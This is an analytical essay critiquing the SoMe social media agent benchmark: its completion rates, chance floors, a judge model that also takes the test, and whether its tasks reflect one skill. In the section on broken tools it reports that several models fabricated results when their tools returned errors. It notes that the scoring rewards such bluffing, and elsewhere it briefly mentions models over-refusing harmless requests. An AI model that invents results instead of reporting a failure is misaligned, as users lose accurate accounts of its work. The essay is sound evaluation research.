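Xue and colleagues concluded that current models cannot handle social media tasks satisfactorily. This conclusion relies on the scores as a measure of skill at those tasks, but the scores also depend on how often the agent produces an answer, how many points it could get by guessing and, on three of the tasks, which model does the grading. The published tables are detailed enough to check much of this. The corrected scores, correlations and standard errors below are new calculations from those tables.

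### Finishing a task and getting it right

The tables also give each agent's completion rate, the share of queries it completes. The averages range from 67% for Llama-3.1-8B to 99% for DeepSeek-V3. Some failures come from small mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes wraps a search request in a print command, which causes an error. Kimi-K2, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes miscopies the name of a data folder, such as by writing 07:05 instead of 07:00.

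Across the 13 models, average score and average completion rate correlate at 0.97. Completion rate alone predicts a model's average score with a typical error of about two points.

Most of this correlation comes from the five models that finish less than 85% of their queries. Among the eight that finish more than 94%, it drops to 0.56, and with so few models the true value could be anything from slightly negative to about 0.9. Completion rate therefore separates the weak models from the strong ones but is little help in ranking the strong ones.

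Comment simulation, where the agent judges whether a given user wrote a given comment, helps distinguish an agent's ability to finish queries from its skill at answering them. Half the correct answers are "yes", so random guessing would score about 50. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 31.1, probably because unfinished queries count as wrong and the model finished only 63% of them. Xue and colleagues don't state this scoring rule, but they say they computed accuracy on the whole test set, which implies it. If so, dividing the score by the completion rate gives the accuracy on finished queries.

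| Model | Comment simulation score | Completion rate (%) | Accuracy on finished queries (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2 | 58.3 | 99.8 | 58.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.0 | 99.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 99.9 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.4 | 99.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 99.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.0 | 97.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 96.5 | 54.4 |
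| GLM-4-32B | 47.1 | 86.6 | 54.4 |
| Devstral-Small | 46.7 | 86.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 44.1 | 83.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | 75.9 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 31.1 | 62.9 | 49.5 |

The raw scores span 27 points, but 11 of the 13 corrected scores lie between 52.7 and 58.4. GLM-4-32B is five points below GPT-4o on raw scores but level with it after correction.

The division also assumes that the queries an agent finished were no easier than the ones it didn't. That may be false, for instance if agents tend to fail on users with very long posting histories. A different correction, which treats every unfinished query as a coin toss, gives GLM-4-32B 53.8 and GPT-4o 54.3, so the two models remain about equal.

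Llama-3.1-8B's result is harder to explain. Its corrected accuracy is almost six standard errors below the 50% expected from a coin toss, too far to be bad luck. A possible reason is that SoMe's scoring program labels undecided replies as errors. If those replies count as completed, dividing by the completion rate doesn't remove them. Xue and colleagues don't define successful completion precisely enough to show whether they do.

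Applying the same division to all eight tasks cuts the range of average scores roughly in half, from 23 points to 12. The corrected averages still correlate at 0.87 with completion, so models that finish more also tend to do better on what they finish. Skill differences are especially large in event detection, where corrected scores range from 11 for Llama-3.1-8B to 55 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The correction also weakens one of the paper's findings. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in reasoning, and it did worse than the original on all eight tasks. Xue and colleagues took this as a sign that better reasoning does not necessarily make a better social media agent. But the correction shrinks the gap between the two models' averages from 19 points to 7. Most of the decline therefore comes from not finishing, and there is much less evidence that the extra training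 harmed the model's understanding of posts and users.

A platform choosing a product can reasonably count unfinished queries as failures, since finishing is part of an agent's job, and the same was true of the misplaced bracket in the tap-water example. Reporting accuracy on finished queries next to the other two numbers is still useful, because failing to finish and answering wrongly need different repairs. A developer can probably fix a stray print command with a few lines of code in the scaffold, but no such fix exists for a model that can't tell one commenter from another.

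### Scores near the chance floor

Behaviour prediction and content recommendation are also yes-or-no tasks with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing at random would score 50 on average in these tasks too. In emotion analysis, an agent that always answered "positive" would be right on 800 of the 2,696 queries and score 29.7.

| Task | Chance floor | Highest score | Models below the floor | Models below it on finished queries (calculated) |
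| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour prediction | 50 | 67.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Content recommendation | 50 | 63.3 | 5 | 0 |
| Comment simulation | 50 | 58.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Emotion analysis | 29.7 | 45.9 | 4 | 0 |

Answering "yes" every time would score higher than five of the 13 models on each of the yes-or-no tasks, mostly because of unfinished queries. But the models that finish nearly all their queries are not far above that baseline either. On comment simulation, GPT-4o's score of 54.4 on finished queries is only 9% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and even Kimi-K2's 58.4 is only 17% of the way.

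Luck doesn't explain most of these small leads. The standard error of a score near 50 on 4,000 queries is 0.8 points, so a score of 54 is about five standard errors above the floor. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because many queries aren't independent, since they share a post or a user. A model that reliably beats chance may still be too inaccurate to be of much use.

Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 may have been tested on far fewer queries, however. With 4,000 queries, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.025. But on comment simulation and recommendation, the two models' scores are 56.00, 62.75, 58.25 and 57.00, and their completion rates are all 99.75 or 99.25. All eight numbers are multiples of 0.25. If the models had been tested on all 4,000 queries, the chance of this would be about one in 100 million. The numbers fit a sample of 400 queries per task, and the same two models'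 results on behaviour prediction fit a sample of 600. SoMe states that accuracy was computed on the whole test set, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

With 400 queries, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Kimi-K2's top score on comment simulation would then be compatible with a true accuracy of 53% to 63%, so the model might be no better than Qwen3-32B on this task. The overall ranking would also be less certain, because sampling error on the yes-or-no tasks alone would give Gemini-2.5-Flash's average a standard error of 0.5 points, which is larger than its 0.35-point lead over Qwen3-32B.

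The models' scores differ more on emotion analysis. GPT-4o scored 31.5, about two standard errors above the floor, and the three Qwen3 models scored between 33.0 and 33.5. Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 scored clearly higher, from 41.9 to 45.9. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst overall average but beat all three Qwen3 models on this task, scoring 37.1, or 43.2 counting only finished queries.

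A breakdown by emotion might explain this result, since a model that rarely answers "emotionless" gets most of the 800 queries with that label wrong. Averaging the accuracy for each of the six emotions would reduce this effect, and a model that always gave the same answer would then score only 16.7. But fear has only 25 queries, so the standard error of its accuracy could be as high as ten points.

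The floor for misinformation detection is less clear because Xue and colleagues don't report how many claims have each of the six ratings. The best score is 51.0, well above the 16.7 that random guessing would give. The scoring also treats all errors alike, so an agent that rates a "barely-true" claim "false" loses as much as one that rates it "true".

SoMe has no human score to show how well agents could do. Xue and colleagues support their pessimistic conclusion by noting that most models stay below 70 on most tasks, but how good a score of 70 is depends on the task. The archive doesn't record users' moods or which posts they saw, so a score of 67 on behaviour prediction might be mediocre or close to the best anyone could do with these data.

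### A judge that also takes the test

Answers in event detection, event summaries and question-answering can be correctly worded in more than one way, so a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and rates it from 0 to 5. It gives separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and relevance in event detection, for accuracy and completeness in summaries, and only for accuracy in question-answering. Xue and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as the judge because it is open, so other researchers can keep running it after companies withdraw their closed models.

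This is a reasonable motive, but Qwen3-32B is also one of the 13 models tested and helped produce some of the reference answers. The paper is inconsistent about which ones. According to the main text, the annotations for event detection, summaries, emotions and question-answering were based on Qwen3-32B, but the appendix lists GPT-4o for the last three. Qwen3-32B came first in question-answering with 80.3, ahead of Qwen3-14B at 77.5 and Kimi-K2 at 77.4.

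The ranking alone doesn't show that Qwen3-32B favoured itself as judge. It also came first in behaviour prediction, where the correct answers come from recorded user actions, and it beat the best model from another family by more there (9.5 points) than in question-answering (2.9 points). On the other two tasks it grades, it came fourth and second, behind Gemini-2.5-Flash both times.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such rankings can be misread. Models from four open families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from another model in its family. The Qwen 2.5 judge gave answers from its own family 62% support on average and answers from other families 46%, an apparent bias of 16 points. But the other three judges also favoured the Qwen answers, giving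 them 54.4% support. The Qwen judge therefore gave them 7.6 points more support than the other judges did, and the rest of the 16-point gap reflected better answers.

All four families showed such a preference, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements of quality. Familiarity may explain part of it, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. In a rerun with smaller judge models, Qwen's preference fell to 3.7 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

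SoMe's judge rates one answer at a time, which seems to leave less room for favouritism than choosing between two. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they rated answers individually. It also measured how often judges wrongly passed answers that had failed a criterion. Qwen3-30B, the judge closest in size to SoMe's, did this 5% to 8% more often for its own answers than for those of unrelated models, depending on the benchmark. Only its result on medical conversations was clearly distinguishable from no bias. At the other extreme, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code.

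Other recent results are mixed. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favoured their own outputs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in Qwen3, Llama or Sarvam judges, and *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a large Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were. A moderate bias in SoMe is therefore plausible but far from certain, and its size has to be measured on SoMe's own answers.

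Even a small bias in the judge's scores would change the top of the ranking. If the judge scored Qwen3-32B three points too high on each task it grades, the model's true average would be 52.9 instead of 54.0, and Kimi-K2 would rank second.

### How well the grades match human ratings

Xue and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen3-32B, against other models and human raters. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 graded all the agents on the same three tasks with the same instructions, and ten people rated the agents' answers on a random sample of 800 instances. The differences between the human ratings and Qwen3-32B's were generally consistent across models, although people separated good agents from bad ones more sharply. Kimi-K2 was lenient and gave more than half of the models an average above 50, while GPT-4.1 tended to be stricter.

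This is fairly good evidence that the judge doesn't badly distort the average ranking on these tasks. It also shows that how high the scores are depends on which model is the judge. A stricter or more lenient judge would move the agents' scores closer to 70 or further from it, even if their answers stayed the same.

The check doesn't show how reliable the judge is on individual answers, because averages can agree even if the judge scores half the answers too high and the rest too low. The published comparison also combines the three tasks, so it can't show whether the grading is sound for question-answering, where Qwen3-32B came first. If the sample followed the number of queries in each task, only about 45 of the 800 instances were event summaries.

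A measure of agreement on individual answers would help, but many papers don't report one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure such as kappa. Caban picked papers to illustrate common failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower. Krippendorff's alpha suits ratings like SoMe's because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 0 and 5. Caban recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and proposes 0.80 where scores decide whether an agent is deployed.

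The existing ratings may also be enough to test for family bias. For each of the 13 models, Xue and colleagues could subtract the average human rating from Qwen3-32B's rating of the same answers. If the difference is larger for the three Qwen3 models than for the others, the judge probably rates its own family too generously. They could also average the grades from several judges, which Pombal and colleagues found reduces self-preference but does not remove it. But a panel of SoMe's three judges would not be neutral, since Kimi-K2 is also one of the models tested and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-4o.

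Reference answers make judging easier because the model only has to compare two texts. Without them, current models can be poor judges of social matters. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, compared four newer models with human experts on 152 examples. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max chose the experts' label 43% to 45% of the time, while a human evaluator chose it 84% of the time. These results are a reason for some caution about SoMe's emotion labels, which also began as a model's judgements.

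### What agents do when their tools fail

Two smaller experiments provide evidence about response processes, meaning how agents reach their answers. Both used 100 event-detection queries. In the first, Xue and colleagues counted how often an agent called the right tools in the right order on the first attempt. Five of the larger models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) did so almost every time, while smaller models made more mistakes with formats, tools or parameters.

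The scores of those five models on event detection still range from 35.9 for DeepSeek-V3 to 54.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Since they all plan their tool use almost perfectly, the difference must come from something else, such as picking real events out of hundreds of posts, or the grading. Part of it may come from the tool that summarizes clusters of posts. This tool runs on whichever model is being tested, so a model that writes poor summaries also gives itself worse material to work from.

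In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the tools' responses with error messages and checked whether agents would pretend to have done the task. DeepSeek-V3 invented results in 13% of cases, Qwen3-32B in 8% and Kimi-K2 in 7%. With only 100 queries per model, these differences could be due to chance, but the behaviour is clearly not limited to small models. The smaller DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B invented results in 14% of cases, and in another 29% it failed to call any tool because it had made up an incorrect request format.

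DeepSeek-V3 also has the highest average completion rate of all 13 models, so a high completion rate doesn't guarantee that an agent bases its answers on the posts it was supposed to read. These percentages come from runs with deliberately broken tools, and invented answers are presumably rarer when the tools work.

Invented answers are a bigger problem for the yes-or-no tasks, where Xue and colleagues didn't run this experiment. An agent that makes up events in Beijing will usually get a low grade, because those events won't match the reference. But an agent that can't open a user's profile and answers "no" anyway will be right about half the time, while one that reports the failure gets no credit. The scoring therefore rewards bluffing, although most users would probably prefer an agent that admits it couldn't find the profile.

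A similar experiment could show whether scores on comment simulation depend on the individual user. Researchers could give the agent the profile and posts of a different, randomly chosen user and measure how much its accuracy falls. If GPT-4o still got about 54% right, its small advantage over chance would come from general knowledge of what comments look like. A drop to 50% would suggest that it recognizes at least a little about individual users.

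### No published scores for newer models

All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025. A May 2026 copy of the project's page explains how to run SoMe with GPT-5 and Claude models but has no scores for them. SoMe's results therefore describe an earlier generation of models and can't show how well the agents of late 2026 handle the same tasks.

Some scores would probably rise simply because newer models are likely to make fewer formatting errors and finish more queries. The best models in the paper already finished nearly all of theirs, so most of the differences caused by unfinished queries would disappear. On comment simulation, this could leave a group of models in the mid-fifties with almost no difference between their scores, unless they have also become better at recognizing authors.

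The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other* describes Social Arena, where the startup Arcada Labs lets five newer models run their own accounts on X. In early results, Claude Opus 4.5 led in views and Grok 4.1 in followers, but none of the five had attracted much of an audience. Social Arena tests posting, which SoMe leaves out entirely, but views and followers are hard to interpret as measures of skill. They also depend on X's recommendation algorithm and on people's curiosity about accounts run by AI, and with only one account per model, these influences can't be separated from the quality of the posts.

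## SoMe and SNS-Bench: whether social media skill is one ability

Xue and colleagues average each model's scores on eight tasks into one number. Treating that number as a measure of social media skill assumes that the eight tasks draw on a common ability. If they do, models that are good at one task should tend to be good at the others.

Scores on SoMe's tasks suggest a single ability, but less strongly when unfinished queries are excluded. Across the benchmark's 13 models, the correlations between pairs of tasks average 0.70, and a single component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much variation as possible, accounts for about three quarters of the differences among models. However, an agent that often fails to finish its queries loses points on every task. When only finished queries are counted, the average correlation falls to 0.44 and the component's share to a little over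 half. (These figures and the other correlations below are new calculations from published tables, except where a source is named.)

Behaviour prediction and content recommendation are almost the same task, so it makes sense that their scores on finished queries correlate at 0.72. Behaviour prediction and emotion analysis also both concern individual users, but their scores correlate at −0.36. With only 13 models, the true value could be from about −0.76 to 0.24, so the two skills may be unrelated. A general ability to understand users should have produced a clearly positive correlation.

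### SNS-Bench

*SNS-Bench* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2025) allows a stricter check. It tested more than 25 language models on 6,658 questions in eight tasks. The models had no agent tools and answered directly from text in the prompt, so they could not fail by miscopying a folder name.

*RedOne 2.0* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks. A model sorts posts by topic, chooses hashtags, matches search queries to posts, answers questions about long posts, extracts names, judges how a post appeals to men and women, picks out the important words in comment threads and writes search queries. The questions come from a platform with over 300 million users, presumably Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote), since Guo and colleagues list the company among their affiliations.

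This is mostly the routine text processing behind a platform's search and labelling. SoMe has no tasks on hashtags or search queries, and SNS-Bench has none on misinformation, breaking events or the recorded behaviour of individual users. Their averages therefore cover rather different work, though either could be taken as a measure of "social media skill".

Guo and colleagues found that SNS-Bench scores followed a scaling law, with larger models doing better in a fairly regular way. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the averages of general-purpose models run from 44.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, which also came last on SoMe, to 64.5 for GLM-4.5. The two benchmarks rank the strong models less consistently. Qwen3-32B beat GPT-4o by four points on SoMe but trailed it by two on SNS-Bench. Rankings can also reverse on single tasks. InternLM3-8B, a small model, scored highest of the general-purpose models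 at picking out important words in comments and lowest at reading comprehension.

### Separating the skill from the format

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics to illustrate how benchmarks should correlate. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent evidence), and more strongly than either does with a geography quiz (discriminant evidence). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is no reason to speak of mathematical ability instead of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

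Test formats complicate this, since two tests may correlate only because both require tool calls. Psychologists deal with the problem by measuring at least two skills in at least two formats and tabulating all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Correlations should be high for the same skill in different formats, lower for different skills in the same format, and lowest for different skills in different formats.

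Eight models appear in both SoMe and the SNS-Bench results from Zhao and colleagues: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and two GLM-4 models. The versions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 may differ between the two. Two pairs of tasks are similar enough to compare in a rough table. SoMe's question-answering resembles SNS-Bench's reading comprehension, and SoMe's content recommendation is loosely similar to SNS-Bench's task of judging a post's appeal to men and women.

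| Tasks compared | Skill | Format | Expected correlation | Calculated, 8 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoMe question-answering, SNS-Bench reading comprehension | Same | Different | High | 0.57 |
| SoMe recommendation, SNS-Bench gender appeal | Same (loosely) | Different | High | 0.67 |
| SoMe question-answering, SoMe recommendation | Different | Same (tools) | Lower | 0.74 |
| SNS-Bench reading comprehension, SNS-Bench gender appeal | Different | Same (text only) | Lower | 0.20 |
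| SoMe question-answering, SNS-Bench gender appeal | Different | Different | Lowest | 0.63 |
| SoMe recommendation, SNS-Bench reading comprehension | Different | Different | Lowest | 0.15 |

The highest correlation, 0.74, is between SoMe's two tasks. Each correlates less with its counterpart in SNS-Bench, which suggests that the tool-using format affects scores more than the skill being tested does. Counting only finished queries lowers the correlation between SoMe's tasks to 0.60, as one would expect if trouble with the tools accounted for some of it.

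I say only "suggests" because eight models are very few. The correlation of 0.57 in the first row is compatible with true values from −0.23 to 0.91, and one odd result affects it a lot. Llama-3.3-70B scored 27.4 on SNS-Bench's reading comprehension, below the 31.3 of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because of a problem with answer formats. Leaving out Llama-3.3-70B raises the correlation to 0.80.

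A proper comparison would use the same questions in both formats. Researchers could paste the relevant posts into the prompt for SoMe's questions, and load SNS-Bench's posts into an archive that agents have to search. They would also need to test many more models, and to run each task again to check that its scores are stable, because unstable scores can't correlate highly with anything.

### Social media skill or general ability

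The overall averages look more encouraging as convergent evidence, since SoMe and SNS-Bench correlate at 0.84 across the eight shared models. But Zhao and colleagues also report each model's average on general benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, mathematics, programming and translation. SNS-Bench correlates at 0.93 with that average, so it agrees with general benchmarks at least as well as with SoMe. SoMe correlates with the general average at 0.72.

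The close link between SNS-Bench and the general benchmarks extends beyond these eight models, with a correlation of 0.84 across 26 general-purpose models. With the general average held constant, SoMe and SNS-Bench still have a correlation of 0.68. This may reflect a separate social media skill, but the interval around the correlation runs from slightly below zero to about 0.95.

General ability might seem to be the single skill behind all the scores. The usual statistical argument for that relies on a latent factor model, which Kearns writes as

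$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores, f gives the model's positions on a smaller number of unobserved factors, L gives how strongly each factor affects each score, and e is the list of errors. If the first factor affects every score and explains most of the variation, researchers may take it for a general ability.

A strong first factor can also arise without a single underlying ability. Suppose eight tasks require eight unrelated skills, but bigger models with more training do better at all of them. If size and training contribute a variance of 4 to each score and the separate skill contributes a variance of 1, any two tasks correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, and the first component explains 82.5% of the variation. Among models of equal size and training, the correlations would be zero. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase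 with age.

Earlier studies that Kearns reviews fit this pattern. In one analysis of 591 models, a general factor explained 66% of the variance in benchmark results, and model size explained 25% of the differences in that factor. In another analysis, of 29 models, the main factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Size is also an incomplete measure of training effort, because two models of equal size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

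Simply subtracting the effect of size would be a mistake, though, because size may raise scores by making a model more capable. Kearns' structured capabilities model therefore treats size as a cause of the capabilities, and the capabilities as causes of the scores, with some measurement error. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores for open models. On measures that penalize complexity, it fitted better than an ordinary latent factor model, and the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than a method based on scaling laws.

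This is a good reason to distrust the first component in SoMe as evidence of one skill. But the leaderboard doesn't test social media agents, so it can't show what would replace that component. Fitting the statistical model to SoMe would require more than 13 language models, as well as the sizes of GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which SoMe lists as not available.

### What happens when a model trains on social media

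Training one model further is a more direct test than comparing different models. In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B extra training on a large amount of social media data. Its SNS-Bench average rose from 52.9 to 66.9, while its average on general benchmarks rose only from 63.0 to 63.8. In an experiment in *RedOne 2.0*, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B mainly on social media tasks, without the other stages of training, raised its SNS-Bench average by 9.3 points but lowered its general average by 6.2.

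So SNS-Bench measures something besides general ability, but probably not a single skill, because RedOne's gains were so uneven. RedOne improved by 41 points at picking out important words in comments, over a third of its total gain, but its score for judging a post's appeal to men and women fell from 88.1 to 70.5. The published scores on that second task are all multiples of 1/193, so it probably has 193 questions, and the fall from 170 correct answers to 136 is too large to be due to chance.

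The training data included the task of finding words to highlight, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the platform labels such words. By Gulliksen's rule about coaching, the gain counts as skill only if work outside the test improves too. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that it did. On a live platform, RedOne reduced users' exposure to harmful posts by 11% and increased clicks on suggested searches by 15%. But they compared RedOne with earlier models that were each trained for a single task, so the results don't show how much of the 14-point gain on SNS-Bench carried over.

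### Testing one dimension against several

With answers to individual questions, researchers can test directly whether one ability is enough to explain the results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for planning in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 11 language models 1,040 problems across eight tasks, varied how much the models could reason, and compared item response models with one to four abilities.

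Abilities can combine in two ways. In a compensatory model, they add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - d)$$

In a noncompensatory model, success requires both:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

The function σ is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, and d, b₁ and b₂ are difficulties. If all difficulties are 0, an agent that is excellent at finding posts (θ₁ = 2) but poor at judging them (θ₂ = −2) has a 50% chance of success under the compensatory model and 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%, under the noncompensatory model. The lower figure seems more realistic for the tap-water rumour, because finding the utility's notice doesn't help an agent that misreads it.

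Huang and colleagues preferred a noncompensatory model with two abilities. The first concerns single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change, and the second concerns the whole problem, such as which facts can ever become true. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. An average over the eight tasks would hide this difference, because it would rise with model size even though the second ability barely changed.

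The statistical case for exactly two abilities is less secure. On held-out answers, the prediction error fell from 0.357 with one ability to 0.325 with two and 0.319 with four, so most of the improvement came from the second. But the one-ability model assumed that all items have equal discrimination, and relaxing that assumption might have narrowed the gap. The BIC result is also sensitive to sample size, because this criterion penalizes extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. The published values imply a sample size of nine, and with ten or more, BIC would have favoured a single ability. The different effects of model size are therefore better evidence than the BIC values.

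Safety benchmarks are a clearer case of scores that reflect more than one trait. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One factor fitted the results badly and explained 47% of the variance, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark were negatively correlated, with correlations as strong as −0.77. Averaging these scores partly cancels out the difference between cautious and permissive models.

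The same could be true of social media work, where an agent that readily labels posts as misinformation will catch more false rumours but also wrongly flag more true ones. SoMe's published averages aren't enough to determine how many abilities its tasks require, because determining that requires each model's answer to each query.

### A theory before a test

Researchers can't tell from statistics alone what the factors mean or which tasks should have been in the analysis, so Freiesleben wants them to write down a nomological network before they build a benchmark. The example to follow is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor. The theory defines reasoning by its place in this structure, including its relations to memory and processing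 speed, so no single task can represent it.

For social media, a first network might treat reading posts, searching an archive, judging evidence and modelling individual users as separate abilities. It would have to make falsifiable predictions. For example, performance at predicting a user's reposts should correlate more with performance at recognizing that user's comments than with programming performance, even among models of similar size. Training on user histories should improve both user-modelling tasks but have little effect on rumour-checking.

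Freiesleben's proposal is harder to follow for social media skill than for reasoning, because there seems to be no established theory of that skill in people to borrow from. A rough network would still be better than none, since a failed prediction would at least show where the theory needs to change.

### An average as an index of work

A developer could also stop claiming to measure an ability. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol without assuming that they share a single hidden cause. An average of task scores could likewise show how much of a given workload an agent completes. Freiesleben notes that Michael Kane similarly distinguished observable attributes from theoretical constructs, and that it is typically the constructs that need a nomological network.

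I think this is the best defence of SoMe's average. If we accept it, low correlations between tasks are no longer a flaw, but unfinished queries and unjustified weights still are.

The scores also need a common unit. Random guessing earns different scores on different SoMe tasks, so a point doesn't represent the same amount of useful work in each. The share of jobs done well enough to use would be a better unit, though an index based on it would still cover only the jobs it includes.

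## Predicting the reactions of real users

Correlations among benchmark scores can't show whether an agent is right about actual people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' predictions with people's answers. In November 2025, 1,511 adults in Serbia read 56 short posts that the researchers had written for the study and said whether they would like or dislike each post, comment on it, share it or do nothing. The researchers then had 27 language models predict these answers.

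Each model received a description of one participant and an instruction to react to the posts as that person would. The description contained basic facts (such as age, education and region), the person's attitudes and habits, or both. With three types of description and 27 models, every participant had 81 artificial counterparts. These agents were simpler than SoMe's because they had no tools and no archive to search.

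### Better than chance, worse than "like"

The agents' answers were 70.7% accurate on average. Bojić and colleagues scored each of the five possible reactions as a separate yes-or-no label, which makes high scores easy to get. Participants shared fewer than 3% of the posts, so an agent that never predicts a share gets that label right 97% of the time. Predicting "no" for all five labels would score 79.3%, although no participant could have answered that way, because doing nothing is one of the labels. Answering "like" to every post, which the instructions allowed, would have scored 76.9%. (This figure and those below without a named source are new calculations from the published frequencies.) The best of the 27 models, Grok 3 Mini Fast, averaged 76.3%, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 62.9%.

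The agents were also too negative and too active. They disliked 36% of the posts, compared with 20% for the participants, and took no action about half as often as people did.

A second experiment kept only the cases in which a participant had liked or disliked a post, and the four best models from the first experiment had to predict which. People chose "like" 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right in 67.0% of cases, so it again did worse than a rule that always answers "like". That rule never identifies a dislike, though. When GPT-5.2 predicted a dislike, it was right 47% of the time, well above the 30% expected from guessing.

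The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the predicted and the actual reaction. It is 0 for any rule that ignores the person and the post, and 1 for perfect prediction. GPT-5.2 scored 0.29, so its predictions reflected who likes what, but only weakly.

A much simpler method did better, with an MCC of 0.36. Bojić and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the words in the posts and the personal descriptions, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. They concluded that the agents were in effect classifying text rather than simulating individuals. Richer descriptions had little effect, which fits this view. Adding attitudes to the basic facts raised accuracy by two points in the first experiment and made almost no difference in the second.

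The regression was trained on the same participants' reactions to other posts, while the agents were given no reactions at all, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. If the held-out posts differed between participants, the regression could also have learned which posts were generally popular. A platform with plenty of reaction data should still probably try the regression first, since it takes far less compute to run, but a platform without such data can't train one.

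Bojić and colleagues also considered the regression better calibrated because its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.20 against 0.33 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 gave only yes-or-no answers, so its Brier score is just its error rate. The regression's probabilities were hardly better than forecasting a 69.7% chance of a like every time, which would have scored about 0.21.

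Every participant in the study saw every post, so "no reaction" means that they saw the post and chose not to react. This avoids a serious flaw in SoMe's behaviour task, where the "no" items are random posts that the user may never have seen. The models are also unlikely to have memorized the answers, which were only weeks or months old. The main weakness is that the reactions were hypothetical. Participants judged each post on its own, without a feed, other people's comments or friends who might see what they shared.

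### Imitating users on X

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) collected political posts that members of the American and German national parliaments made on X in the first half of 2023, along with replies from ordinary users. After filtering, they kept only the most active accounts.

They set three tasks. In one, a model received a topic and a politician's name and party, and wrote a post in that politician's style. In another, it wrote a user's reply to a post, with the user's earlier replies as examples. For both, they compared two versions of a small Llama model, one that received only a prompt and one that was fine-tuned (trained further) on real posts or replies. For the third task, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether a given user would reply to a given post.

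Generated text is harder to score than a predicted like. One measure, BLEU, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how many short word sequences the generated text shares with the original. Another is the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings, where smaller is better.

| Task and measure | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing posts: BLEU, prompted → fine-tuned | 0.015 → 0.085 | 0.009 → 0.025 |
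| Writing replies: BLEU, prompted → fine-tuned | 0.019 → 0.239 | 0.005 → 0.021 |
| Writing replies: distance in meaning, prompted → fine-tuned | 2.01 → 1.43 | 3.86 → 2.89 |
| Predicting whether a user replies: accuracy | 97% | 71% |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal with English replies and much less with German ones. The 97% for predicting whether a user will reply is probably too high. Münker and colleagues report the result from the split into training and test data that scored best on the test data, which favours lucky splits. They also treated every unanswered post as one the user had decided not to answer, so many cases may have been easy to classify. It would be useful to compare the classifier with a rule that predicts a reply whenever the user has replied to that politician before.

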